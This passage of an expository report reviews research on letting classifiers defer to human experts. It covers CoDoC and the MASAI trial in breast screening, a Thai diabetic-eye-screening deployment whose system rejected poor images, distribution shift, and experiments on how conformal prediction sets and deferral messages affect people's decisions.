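Some of the other gains partly trade one kind of error for another. In the tests, a loss of up to 5 percentage points counted as acceptable. When CoDoC aimed for sensitivity and deferred to double reading, sensitivity rose by 3.4 points and specificity fell by 1.0. In 10,000 women with 160 cancers, that is about 5 more cancers found and 98 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues also write that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading, while requiring 15% of one reader's workload. It was more specific than double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points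 lower, or about 13 of the 414 cancers. The NYU figures are based on only about 30 cancers, so detecting one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity by about 3 points.

For tuberculosis, the records covered 23,954 people who had chest X-rays at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC learned the bands from half of the records and was tested on the other half. Five commercial models and a group of radiologists had judged whether each person needed a laboratory test. With three of the models, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the model alone, and it needed a human reading for one in every three or four people. CoDoC did not improve on the other two models, which were the strongest.

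Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether any rule based on the score could have helped with those two. They allowed CoDoC up to ten bands and let it learn from the test cases themselves, which gives an upper limit on how well such a rule could perform. That limit was barely above the model's performance alone. A bank could run the same check on old loans before hiring anyone to review applications.

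All of these results come from past records, so CoDoC did not affect which images clinicians read. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical. For each deferred case, the researchers used the decision the clinician had made at the time. The comparison assumes that clinicians would read a queue selected by CoDoC as well as they read their ordinary list.

### A randomised trial of scores that set the amount of reading

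The strongest evidence from live use comes from a more cautious arrangement, in which a score determines how many radiologists read an image. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to either ordinary double reading or reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above the system also marked suspicious areas.

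Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. These are the figures for the AI-supported group:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |
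| No score | 306 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The score separated the women well, with 85% of the detected cancers in 7% of them. Radiologists found 244 cancers among the scored women and 203 in the control group, and the scored women's scans needed 44% fewer readings. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Finding more cancers at screening is not enough to show that single reading is safe, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 38 to 60. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

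*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it in the full trial of 105,934 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval was below the trial's limit of 1.20, so AI support passed the test of being not much worse. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the ratio as a 12% reduction, but the interval also allows for an increase of up to 18%. Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the workload in the full trial was 44.2% lower with AI support.

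This is good evidence that a score can safely reduce human reading, at least under the trial's conditions. Radiologists at one centre read all the images, which came from one type of mammography machine, and 15 of the 16 radiologists had more than two years of experience. The trial also can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks, which probably helped radiologists find cancers. And a radiologist still read every image, whereas CoDoC would let the model decide most cases alone.

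A Spanish trial went further by having no one read the images that the software classed as low-risk. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the trial applied both this strategy and the usual one to the same 31,301 women, and that the new strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. A summary on cancer.fr reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. However, removing readers also led to more false alarms, and the number of women called back for more tests rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit. The figures don't include how many cancers appeared later in women whose images no one had read.

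### When the cases or the model change

CoDoC's error rates for each band come from past cases. Suppose the hospital in the invented example buys a new scanner, and the model begins to give low scores to cancers it used to recognise. Its error rate in the 0–20% band rises from 2% to 10%, while the clinicians' rate stays at 5%. The model now makes 70 errors in that band, where clinicians would make 35, but CoDoC still leaves those cases to the model. CoDoC receives only the score, so it can't distinguish an unfamiliar image with a low score from an ordinary healthy one.

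The US community centre study doesn't fully test this problem, because Dvijotham and colleagues first learned new bands from 8,783 local cases. The improvement shows that a hospital can adapt CoDoC to new patients when it knows that they differ and has their outcomes. It doesn't show what happens when a shift goes unnoticed. Collecting outcomes can also take a long time. Follow-up lasted 39 months in England, though only 120 days at NYU.

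A software update can have the same effect as a change of patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one AI system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. This is an improvement, but it changes the risk associated with a score just below the top, so a hospital using learned bands would have to relearn them. The meaning of a score can vary even without an update. Transpara's developers intended each score to cover about a tenth of examinations, but in MASAI only 7% received a 10.

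Pearson tested learning to defer under an unannounced shift. The task was to judge synthetic bank account applications that an alert model had flagged as possible fraud. Pearson added random noise to 20% of the test cases and compared two fixes, both of which measure how common similar cases were in the training data.

One fix multiplies the model's raw scores by a density between 0 and 1, which is low where data are sparse. If the log-odds of fraud are 3, the model gives a probability of 95%. At a density of 0.1, the log-odds shrink to 0.3 and the probability to 57%. The system's estimate of each expert's accuracy moves towards that expert's past average. If that average is 80%, for example, it is higher than the model's 57%, so the case tends to go to a person.

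The other repair checks for familiarity before anything else. For each class $y$, it sets a minimum density $\hat q_y$ from separate calibration cases and forms the prediction set

$$C(x) = \{\,y : \hat p(x \mid y) \geq \hat q_y\,\}$$

If the set is empty, the case resembles neither past frauds nor past honest applications. It goes straight to the expert with the best average record among those who can take more cases. All other cases go through ordinary learning to defer.

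The table gives the average cost of errors per 100 applications, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer as 0.056. Five simulated experts handled 40% of the cases.

| Noise added | Ordinary learning to defer | Density-adjusted scores | Unfamiliar cases sent straight to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5.07 | 4.93 | 5.06 |
| Categories only | 5.07 | 4.80 | 4.81 |
| Low | 5.55 | 5.17 | 5.18 |
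| Medium | 5.84 | 5.41 | 5.25 |
| High | 5.89 | 5.48 | 4.83 |

Sending unfamiliar cases straight to people cut the cost by 18% when noise was high, but made no difference when only the numerical columns were noisy. The method did better with high noise than with low noise, probably because strong noise is easy to recognise. OpenAutoNLU's gibberish raised the same difficulty, because a detector that finds scrambled inputs may miss a realistic new type of fraud.

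The evidence about the experts is weaker. Pearson generated their mistakes from a formula, so these results don't show whether real fraud analysts would cope with unfamiliar applications. If analysts do no better than the model, sending them every application with an empty set only adds work.

### When the clinicians change

Deferral rules also learn from the opinions of past clinicians. On the English mammograms, CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader whose opinions it had not learned from, by an average of 5.4 and 0.9 points respectively. Those readers worked in the same programme as the ones it had learned from, so the result is weak evidence of how CoDoC would perform in a hospital with differently trained staff.

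A person's accuracy varies with fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the deferral rule a record of each expert's recent successes and failures, and a sequence model uses that record to predict how reliable the expert will be next. In tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech, this method adapted better to changes in experts' reliability than earlier methods. It would be harder to use in cancer screening, where a reader's mistake may take years to emerge, than in work where someone checks answers the same day.

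The deferral rule can change how people perform. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) points out that when one class is rare, deferral can fill a person's queue with cases of a single class. Suppose 16 of 1,000 women have cancer, and the system defers 200 women, 12 of whom have it. A radiologist who used to see one cancer in about 60 images now sees one in 17. That may make the radiologist quicker to suspect cancer, in which case the old error rates would no longer apply. CoDoC's tests couldn't have shown this effect, because the clinicians had read ordinary lists of cases. The designers of MASAI tried to use the effect, expecting that radiologists who knew a woman's risk score would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

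### When there are too few reviewers

In the invented example, CoDoC would defer 200 cases. If clinicians have time for only 150, they should first read the 120 cases in the 20–40% band, where each reading prevents 0.20 errors on average. The other 30 readings should go to the 60–80% band, where each prevents 0.15. The 150 readings would prevent 28.5 errors on average.

With several experts, the best person for one case may be needed more on another. Pearson's system therefore assigns a whole batch at once:

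$$\max_{A}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{a} P(\text{correct} \mid x_i, a)\, A_{i,a} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i A_{i,a} = H_a, \;\; \sum_a A_{i,a} = 1$$

Here $A_{i,a}$ is 1 if decision-maker $a$ gets case $i$, and $H_a$ is the number of cases that $a$ handles in the batch. Suppose two analysts can each take one of two cases. Analyst 1 has a 95% chance of being right on case A and 90% on case B, and analyst 2 has 90% on A and 60% on B. Giving analyst 1 their stronger case, A, and analyst 2 case B yields 1.55 correct decisions on average, while swapping the cases yields 1.80.

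Changing how cases are assigned does not add reviewers, and a change in the data may increase the number of deferred cases just when the model is least reliable. In MASAI, the 306 examinations that Transpara did not score went to standard double reading, which was easy to arrange because they made up only 0.8% of the total. If 20% of a bank's applications are unfamiliar and its staff can review only 10% of all applications, half of the unfamiliar ones must either wait or go back to the model.

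## What happened when an eye-screening system in Thailand refused images

In Thailand, a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses gave it, whereas Transpara left fewer than 1% of examinations in the Swedish trial without a score. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how this affected nurses' work at 11 clinics. The study is one of the few close accounts of abstention in everyday use, although Google did not build the model with AutoML. When the system rejected a poor image, the clinic had to decide what to do with the patient.

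### Screening before and after the system arrived

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, and it can cause blindness if doctors find it too late. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes, but a 2017 report put the actual figure at around 50%, according to *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (Heaven, 2020) reports that Thailand has 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients. Because specialists are scarce, nurses and other staff photograph the retina in local clinics, and a specialist elsewhere reads the images.

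Before the Google system arrived, a nurse looked at each photograph first. Most nurses told Beede and colleagues that they could recognise the disease but not judge how severe it was. They emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and the answers typically came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying images by instant message and usually got a reply within days. Heaven reports waits of up to ten weeks.

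With the new system, the nurse uploaded the photograph and could in principle get a result in less than ten minutes, while the patient was still there. Nurses hoped to learn from the results and to use them as proof when doctors dismissed the nurses' readings.

### What the system did with a poor photograph

Google's developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set a minimum image quality. The system labelled images below that minimum "ungradable" and gave no diagnosis. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that a blur or dark area may hide parts of the eye needed for a definite result.

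A quality check can catch mistakes that a confidence threshold would let through. If a leaking blood vessel lies in a dark corner of the photograph, the rest may look normal, and the model could label the eye healthy with high confidence.

At first, the study's protocol referred every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist. This was a crude form of deferral, because patients had to travel before anyone had checked whether a specialist could read the existing image. CoDoC, by contrast, learns from past cases where clinicians do better than the model. The researchers later changed the protocol so that an eye specialist reviewed the ungradable image together with the patient's medical records, and referred the patient only if that seemed necessary.

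### Why so many images failed

The researchers regularly visited the clinics, which were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses. The patients had agreed to take part in a medically supervised study of the system's accuracy that ran at the same time.

No one could have predicted the refusals from an earlier test, which used only gradable images. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, 2018) evaluated the model on 25,326 such images from Thailand's national screening programme. Accuracy on these images can be excellent even if the system would reject many photographs in a clinic.

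Poor lighting was one cause of ungradable images. A retinal camera photographs the back of the eye through the pupil, which narrows in a bright room, and Okolo (2020) notes in *AI in the "Real World"* that clinics lacked rooms suited to taking high-quality images. Eye drops that widen the pupil would make more images gradable, but they take time to work. Nurses had little time, since some screened dozens of patients an hour, and even 30 an hour leaves only two minutes for each patient.

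The internet connection delayed screening even when the images were good. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, or two to three minutes per patient with one photograph per eye. That is at least as long as the nurse in the example has for the whole visit. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

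### Who bore the cost

Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs that the system had rejected. They were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease and thought the referral was unnecessary.

Under the original rule, patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Okolo also notes the stress of a possible false positive.

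Some patients who are referred elsewhere never go. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. Attendance in Thailand may well be different, but low attendance can considerably reduce the number of cases that screening finds. Suppose 100 people at a clinic have the disease, the system refuses the images of 20, and it detects 91% of cases among the other 80, or about 73. If all 20 refused patients see a specialist who makes no mistakes, screening finds 93 cases. If only 22% of them go, it finds 77, and a published sensitivity of 91% would not describe either result.

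Getting a quick result may itself make people more willing to travel for specialist care. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that people outside Thailand who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up. A patient whose image the system refuses gets no quick result and is told to go elsewhere.

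### Refusing, guessing or asking someone

The case for refusing a poor image is strong if the alternative is a guess. A patient who is wrongly told that their eyes are healthy may not come back until the next round of screening, and can lose sight in the meantime. Suppose 100 of 1,000 poor images come from people with the disease, and the model would detect only 60% of those cases. Grading the images anyway would falsely reassure 40 people.

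But the clinics could also show the image to a person. Beede notes that clinicians with different experience and equipment can grade different images. Suppose the system refuses images from 20 patients, and a specialist can read 12 of them and finds disease in two. Only those two patients and the eight with unreadable images need to travel, so the number of journeys falls from 20 to 10. For some of the eight, a retake wouldn't help because a cataract is clouding the picture, and they should see an eye doctor anyway.

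The nurses looked at retinas every day, so their belief that many refused images were healthy deserves some weight, but it doesn't justify sending those patients home. Nurses varied in how well they read the images, and even retina specialists missed about 15% of sight-threatening cases in the later Thai study. Heaven mentions training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases, which would be safer if a specialist checked a sample of their decisions.

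The original rule was in one respect worse than having no system. In the old workflow, an ophthalmologist looked at every photograph before deciding whether the patient had to travel. Automatic referral removed that step without replacing it when the model could not grade an image, and the amended protocol restored it. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company with a rival system, made a similar point when he told Heaven that AI has to fit into a process where people discuss sources of uncertainty rather than simply reject them.

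*A "Do No Harm" Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* treats the deployment as a "no-go" case that reduced the quality of care. That conclusion is too strong to draw from observations and interviews, which can reveal delays and needless journeys but can't measure whether more or fewer patients kept their sight. Okolo argues more modestly that the researchers should have studied the clinics' workflows and involved nurses and patients before deploying the system. The researchers had medical supervision and were working ahead of any wide release, but taking test photographs in the clinics' own rooms for a few days would probably have exposed the problem. Beede and colleagues have since held design workshops with nurses, camera operators and specialists at future sites.

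### How much staff time refusals use

If a clinic screens 100 patients a day, the system refuses 20% of them, and each refusal needs ten minutes of extra review, the extra work takes 20 × 10 = 200 minutes a day, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. The table also shows refusal rates of 8% and 39%, the ends of the range that Retinal Physician gives for images in the Thai prospective study.

| Patients refused | Extra reviews a day | Staff time | Share of one eight-hour day |
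|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 | 1 h 20 min | 17% |
| 20% | 20 | 3 h 20 min | 42% |
| 39% | 39 | 6 h 30 min | 81% |

The system saves specialists time only if reviewing the refusals takes less time than reading every patient's photographs. If a specialist normally needs two minutes per patient, reading all 100 patients' photographs takes 200 minutes, the same as reviewing 20 refusals at ten minutes each. The system would then save specialists no time, although 80 patients would get their results sooner. If each review took four minutes instead of ten, the specialist would spend 80 minutes on refusals and save two hours a day.

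Retaking the photograph can reduce the workload. Suppose a retake takes the nurse three minutes and works half the time. The 20 retakes take 60 minutes and reviewing the ten images that fail again takes 100, for a total of 160 minutes. Retakes lower the total if more than 30% of them succeed. They also move work from the specialist to the nurse, who may be busier.

The example is about patients, whereas the figure from the clinics is about images. If a system takes one image per eye and each image independently has a 20% chance of being refused, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of patients have at least one refused image. If a bright room or a hurried nurse spoils both images, the share is closer to 20%.

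Screening 60% of 4.5 million people nationwide would cover 2.7 million patients. At a 20% refusal rate, 540,000 of them would need a review, which would take 90,000 hours in total. If 200 retinal specialists shared the work, each would spend 450 hours on it, or about 11 working weeks. General ophthalmologists could do some of the reviews, but the shortage of specialists was the reason for trying the system.

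### The prospective study of 2022

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported the system's accuracy at nine primary care sites. It covered 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020, so it was probably the accuracy study that ran alongside the fieldwork. The system gave its result during the visit, and regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. A panel of three US specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

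For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists. The system was therefore at least as good as the specialists who would otherwise have read the images, which is a strong reason to use it on photographs it can grade.

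The study is less informative about images the system can't grade. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues report that 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, were referred because of retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight, so ungradable images alone must account for a smaller share. Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% but doesn't explain what varied. If the range reflects differences between sites, the room and the camera operator may matter as much as the model, and a clinic can't plan its staffing from a national average.

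Specialists read every image in the study, so it also couldn't measure how much of their time the system would save in ordinary use. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven", including more objective judgement of which images are ungradable. They also point out that the existing graders in Thailand's programme are not retina specialists. If they reviewed the refused images, they might do worse than the specialists in the study.

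### Expansion since then

The model is now used much more widely. Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that it has been used in more than one million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia, with results in as little as two minutes. They give no refusal rate and no separate figure for Thailand. If the system still refused one patient in five, about 200,000 of those screenings would have needed a person to step in, but better cameras, training or software may have lowered the rate considerably.

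Thailand's government is planning AI eye screening on a larger scale. In November 2026, the Thai news site Sanook carried a press release announcing that the health ministry and the drug company Bayer were promoting AI retinal screening with a target of 4 million people. This screening may not use Google's model. The ministry has also registered a study, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, that compares screening by AI with screening by healthcare staff. The study would be useful to clinics only if it counted the patients whose images the AI refuses and followed them until someone had examined their eyes.

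## How people use a machine's doubt in experiments

When a clinic sends a specialist an image the model declined to classify, the specialist might also see the model's best guess, a list of possible answers, a note that the model has deferred, or nothing else. Researchers have compared these choices in experiments with paid volunteers and with clinicians. They did not build their models with AutoML, but the displays need only a classifier's output, which an AutoML system also produces.

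### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common version, which leaves the model unchanged but needs labelled cases not used in training. Suppose a bank's model predicts whether a borrower will repay on time, repay late or default. The bank has 99 such cases for calibration and wants its sets to contain the true outcome 90% of the time.

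1. For each calibration case, the bank takes the probability that the model gave to the true outcome and subtracts it from 1. If the model gave late repayment a 30% chance and the borrower did repay late, the score is 0.70. A high score therefore means a poor prediction.
2. The bank sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. In general, the cutoff is the score with rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate and $n$ the number of calibration cases. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90.
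3. For a new applicant, the bank calculates a score for each possible outcome and keeps those at or below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, each set contains every outcome with a probability of at least 15%:

| Applicant | On time | Late | Default | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 6% | 2% | On time |
| B | 55% | 35% | 10% | On time, late |
| C | 40% | 32% | 28% | On time, late, default |

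The 90% comes from the same ranking argument that limits CALD's false alarms. If the new applicant comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of the true outcome, which the bank doesn't know yet, has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 of all 100 scores. In that case the set contains the true outcome. Vischia (2025), in *Think Your Deep Learning Model Works?*, gives both sides of the guarantee:

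$$1-\alpha \;\leq\; P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\leq\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Here $C(X)$ is the set for a new case and $Y$ is its true outcome. The upper limit, 91% in the example, applies if no two scores are equal. The lower limit holds for any model, although a poor model will produce large sets. With eight calibration cases, the rule would require the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so every set would have to contain every possible outcome.

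Prediction sets are less useful when there are only two outcomes. Vischia warns that the method "doesn't work" in such cases, because a set containing both outcomes doesn't narrow the user's choice. That is a little too strong, since a bank could respond to such a set by sending the loan application to an officer.

### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee is an average over many applicants. If 80% of applicants are salaried and 20% self-employed, sets that contain the true outcome for 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones reach 90% overall. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe the guarantee as an individual one. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage a bank gets will typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and halving that difference takes about four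 times as many cases.

The ranking argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. A distribution shift breaks this condition. If the self-employed come to make up 80% of applicants, the bank would still label its sets "90%", but the same cutoff would give a coverage of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

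To correct for a change in the inputs alone, Vischia describes giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. The weights would be the ratios from the CALD example, 4 for self-employed borrowers and 0.25 for salaried ones. Weighting raises the cutoff and enlarges the sets, but it doesn't help if the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Other methods adjust the cutoff after recent misses, which is slow when loan outcomes arrive late.

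Good coverage doesn't guarantee a sensible prediction set either. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often also contained unlikely ones.

### Labelling familiar and distorted photographs

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could use such lists. They preregistered the study, fixing their analysis before collecting the data. They recruited 600 people online. Each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from a searchable catalogue of 1,000 labels, and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

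The experiment had four groups of 150 people. The first had no help. The second saw the model's most likely label and its probability, and the third saw the ten most likely labels with their probabilities. The fourth saw a prediction set built for 95% coverage, sorted by the model's confidence but without the probabilities. Each person saw 16 photographs. Four were ordinary, and the other 12 were out-of-distribution because the researchers had distorted them with heavy blur, snow or frost.

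Prediction sets did not help with photographs that were easy for the model. On easy distorted photographs, people shown a set were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 85.7% for people shown ten answers and 89.6% for people shown one. Sets helped most when they were short and the photographs were ordinary but hard. When those sets averaged 8 labels, people shown a set were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% with ten answers and 55.6% with one, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. On hard photographs whose sets averaged about 51 labels, accuracy with a set was 52.8%.

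Hard distorted photographs are the closest to the unfamiliar inputs that a deployed model meets. Zhang and colleagues divided them by the length of the model's prediction set:

| Hard distorted photographs | No help | One answer | Ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shorter sets (30 labels on average)** | | | | |
| People's accuracy | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Displays that included the true label | none | 0% | 60% | 90% |
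| **Longer sets (91 labels on average)** | | | | |
| People's accuracy | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |
| Displays that included the true label | none | 10% | 20% | 90% |

People did better with prediction sets than with the other two displays in both groups. But in the second group, people with no help did just as well as those shown prediction sets, and the one-answer and ten-answer displays made people do considerably worse. A wrong suggestion can apparently be worse than none. People also struggled to find the right answer in a long list. The sets contained it nine times out of ten, but participants chose it only about half the time.

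The test conditions were favourable to prediction sets. Distortion breaks the coverage guarantee, but the sets for the test photographs happened to include the correct label 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that coverage on distorted photographs was usually nearer 80%. The distorted photographs also still showed objects from the catalogue. If a photograph showed something entirely new, the catalogue would have no correct label for a set to include.

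Each group had only ten photographs, and the groups differed in more than the length of their sets. People without help were right more than twice as often on the photographs with longer sets, even though the machine learning model was less certain about them. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between individual photographs, so the intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about new images.

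### Short sets and fixed lists

Zhang and colleagues showed probabilities with their fixed lists but not with their sets, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the probabilities from the effect of the sets. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, left probabilities out of both. Their preregistered trial had three tasks: recognising an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, they randomly assigned 50 people to get no help, 50 to see the model's top three answers and 50 to see a conformal prediction set.

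They matched the coverage of the sets to that of the top-three lists, so both kinds of list contained the true answer about equally often. The sets were shorter on average and varied in length with the model's uncertainty:

| Task | Model's accuracy alone | Average set size | Advantage of sets over top three (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
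| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among participants, and 0.5 counts as a medium effect. All three differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with the top three. Sets made people faster on the name task, but not clearly faster on the other two.

Much of the benefit came from sets with a single answer. When Cresswell and colleagues gave another 50 people longer sets for the emotion task, averaging 2.77 answers with the same intended coverage, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about equally well with sets of a given length in both versions, but the second version produced fewer one-answer sets. So the sets helped mainly by showing people when the model was confident. That is useful in routine cases, but less so for a loan officer who receives only the doubtful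 ones.

Both experiments found that short sets help and that accuracy drops as sets get longer, which helps reconcile their seemingly different headline results. Cresswell and colleagues had at most 20 possible answers, so even their long sets were short compared with those of Zhang and colleagues. The Cresswell trial also used only data from the same source as the calibration cases, so it gives no evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

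### Unequal benefits

Sets helped more with some objects than others. People tended to do worse with sets than without them on objects that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries. The same researchers, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, examined this uneven effect in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), using new preregistered trials on three tasks. For each group in the data, they measured how much sets raised people's accuracy compared with no help. They defined disparate impact as the largest difference between two groups' gains. If the largest gain were 10 points and the smallest were 4, the disparate impact would be 6 points.

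The sets again improved accuracy in most cases, but the gains were unequal across groups. The usual remedy, which gives each group its own cutoff so that every group's sets contain the true answer equally often, made the inequality worse. In the bank's example, raising coverage for self-employed applicants from 70% to 90% would require longer sets, while salaried applicants would get shorter ones. People do better with short sets, so loan officers would gain most on the salaried applicants, whom the model already handled well. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the average length of the sets equal across groups instead. The bank's sets would then miss the true outcome more often for some groups than for others.

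### Telling a person that the machine has deferred

A set still shows the person the model's suggestions, but a system that defers to the person can withhold them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested what to tell people when a system defers. Participants decided whether a photograph from an automatic camera in the Serengeti contained an animal, which is hard when the animal is distant or camouflaged.

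The researchers set the deferral rule so that the model deferred on about 1% of the photographs, those whose scores fell within a learned band. They showed 198 people 80 of these photographs. For 20 of them, participants saw only a message that the model had deferred. For another 20 they saw only its prediction, for 20 they saw both, and for 20 neither. Participants did not know that the model had deferred on all 80.

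| Average accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3 points on average, and showing them its prediction lowered it by 2.4. Both effects were statistically significant. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message made people expect a difficult image and look harder, but they did not record how long people looked.

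When people saw the prediction without the deferral message, a correct one raised their accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the model on photographs it got right, so a correct prediction changed few answers. Their opinions were more divided on the photographs it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could mislead more of them. People were also more likely to follow the prediction when they were unsure of their own answer.

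The size of this harm depends on how the researchers chose the photographs. The model was right on half of the photographs they selected, but on 57.7% of all those it deferred. If correct and wrong predictions kept the same effects, the average loss at 57.7% would be 0.7 points instead of 1.8, and showing the predictions would help if more than 63% of them were right. Hiding the prediction is therefore a sensible default only when deferred predictions are little better than guesses. Many of the humility rules described earlier would flag predictions that are right much more often than that.

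### When clinicians miss more after a deferral

Bondi and colleagues did not expect their exact results to carry over to other tasks, and a newer experiment with clinicians supports that caution. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients described in an online survey. All the patients had acute respiratory failure. Each could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none, and each disease has its own standard treatment.

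Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. A patient's case might therefore include predictions for pneumonia and heart failure but a deferral for COPD. The table covers only the diseases for which the system would defer:

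| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Those predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points, which is strong evidence of over-reliance. Withholding that advice eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments after a deferral than they did with no AI involved. In this illness, missing a needed treatment may be more harmful than giving an unneeded one.

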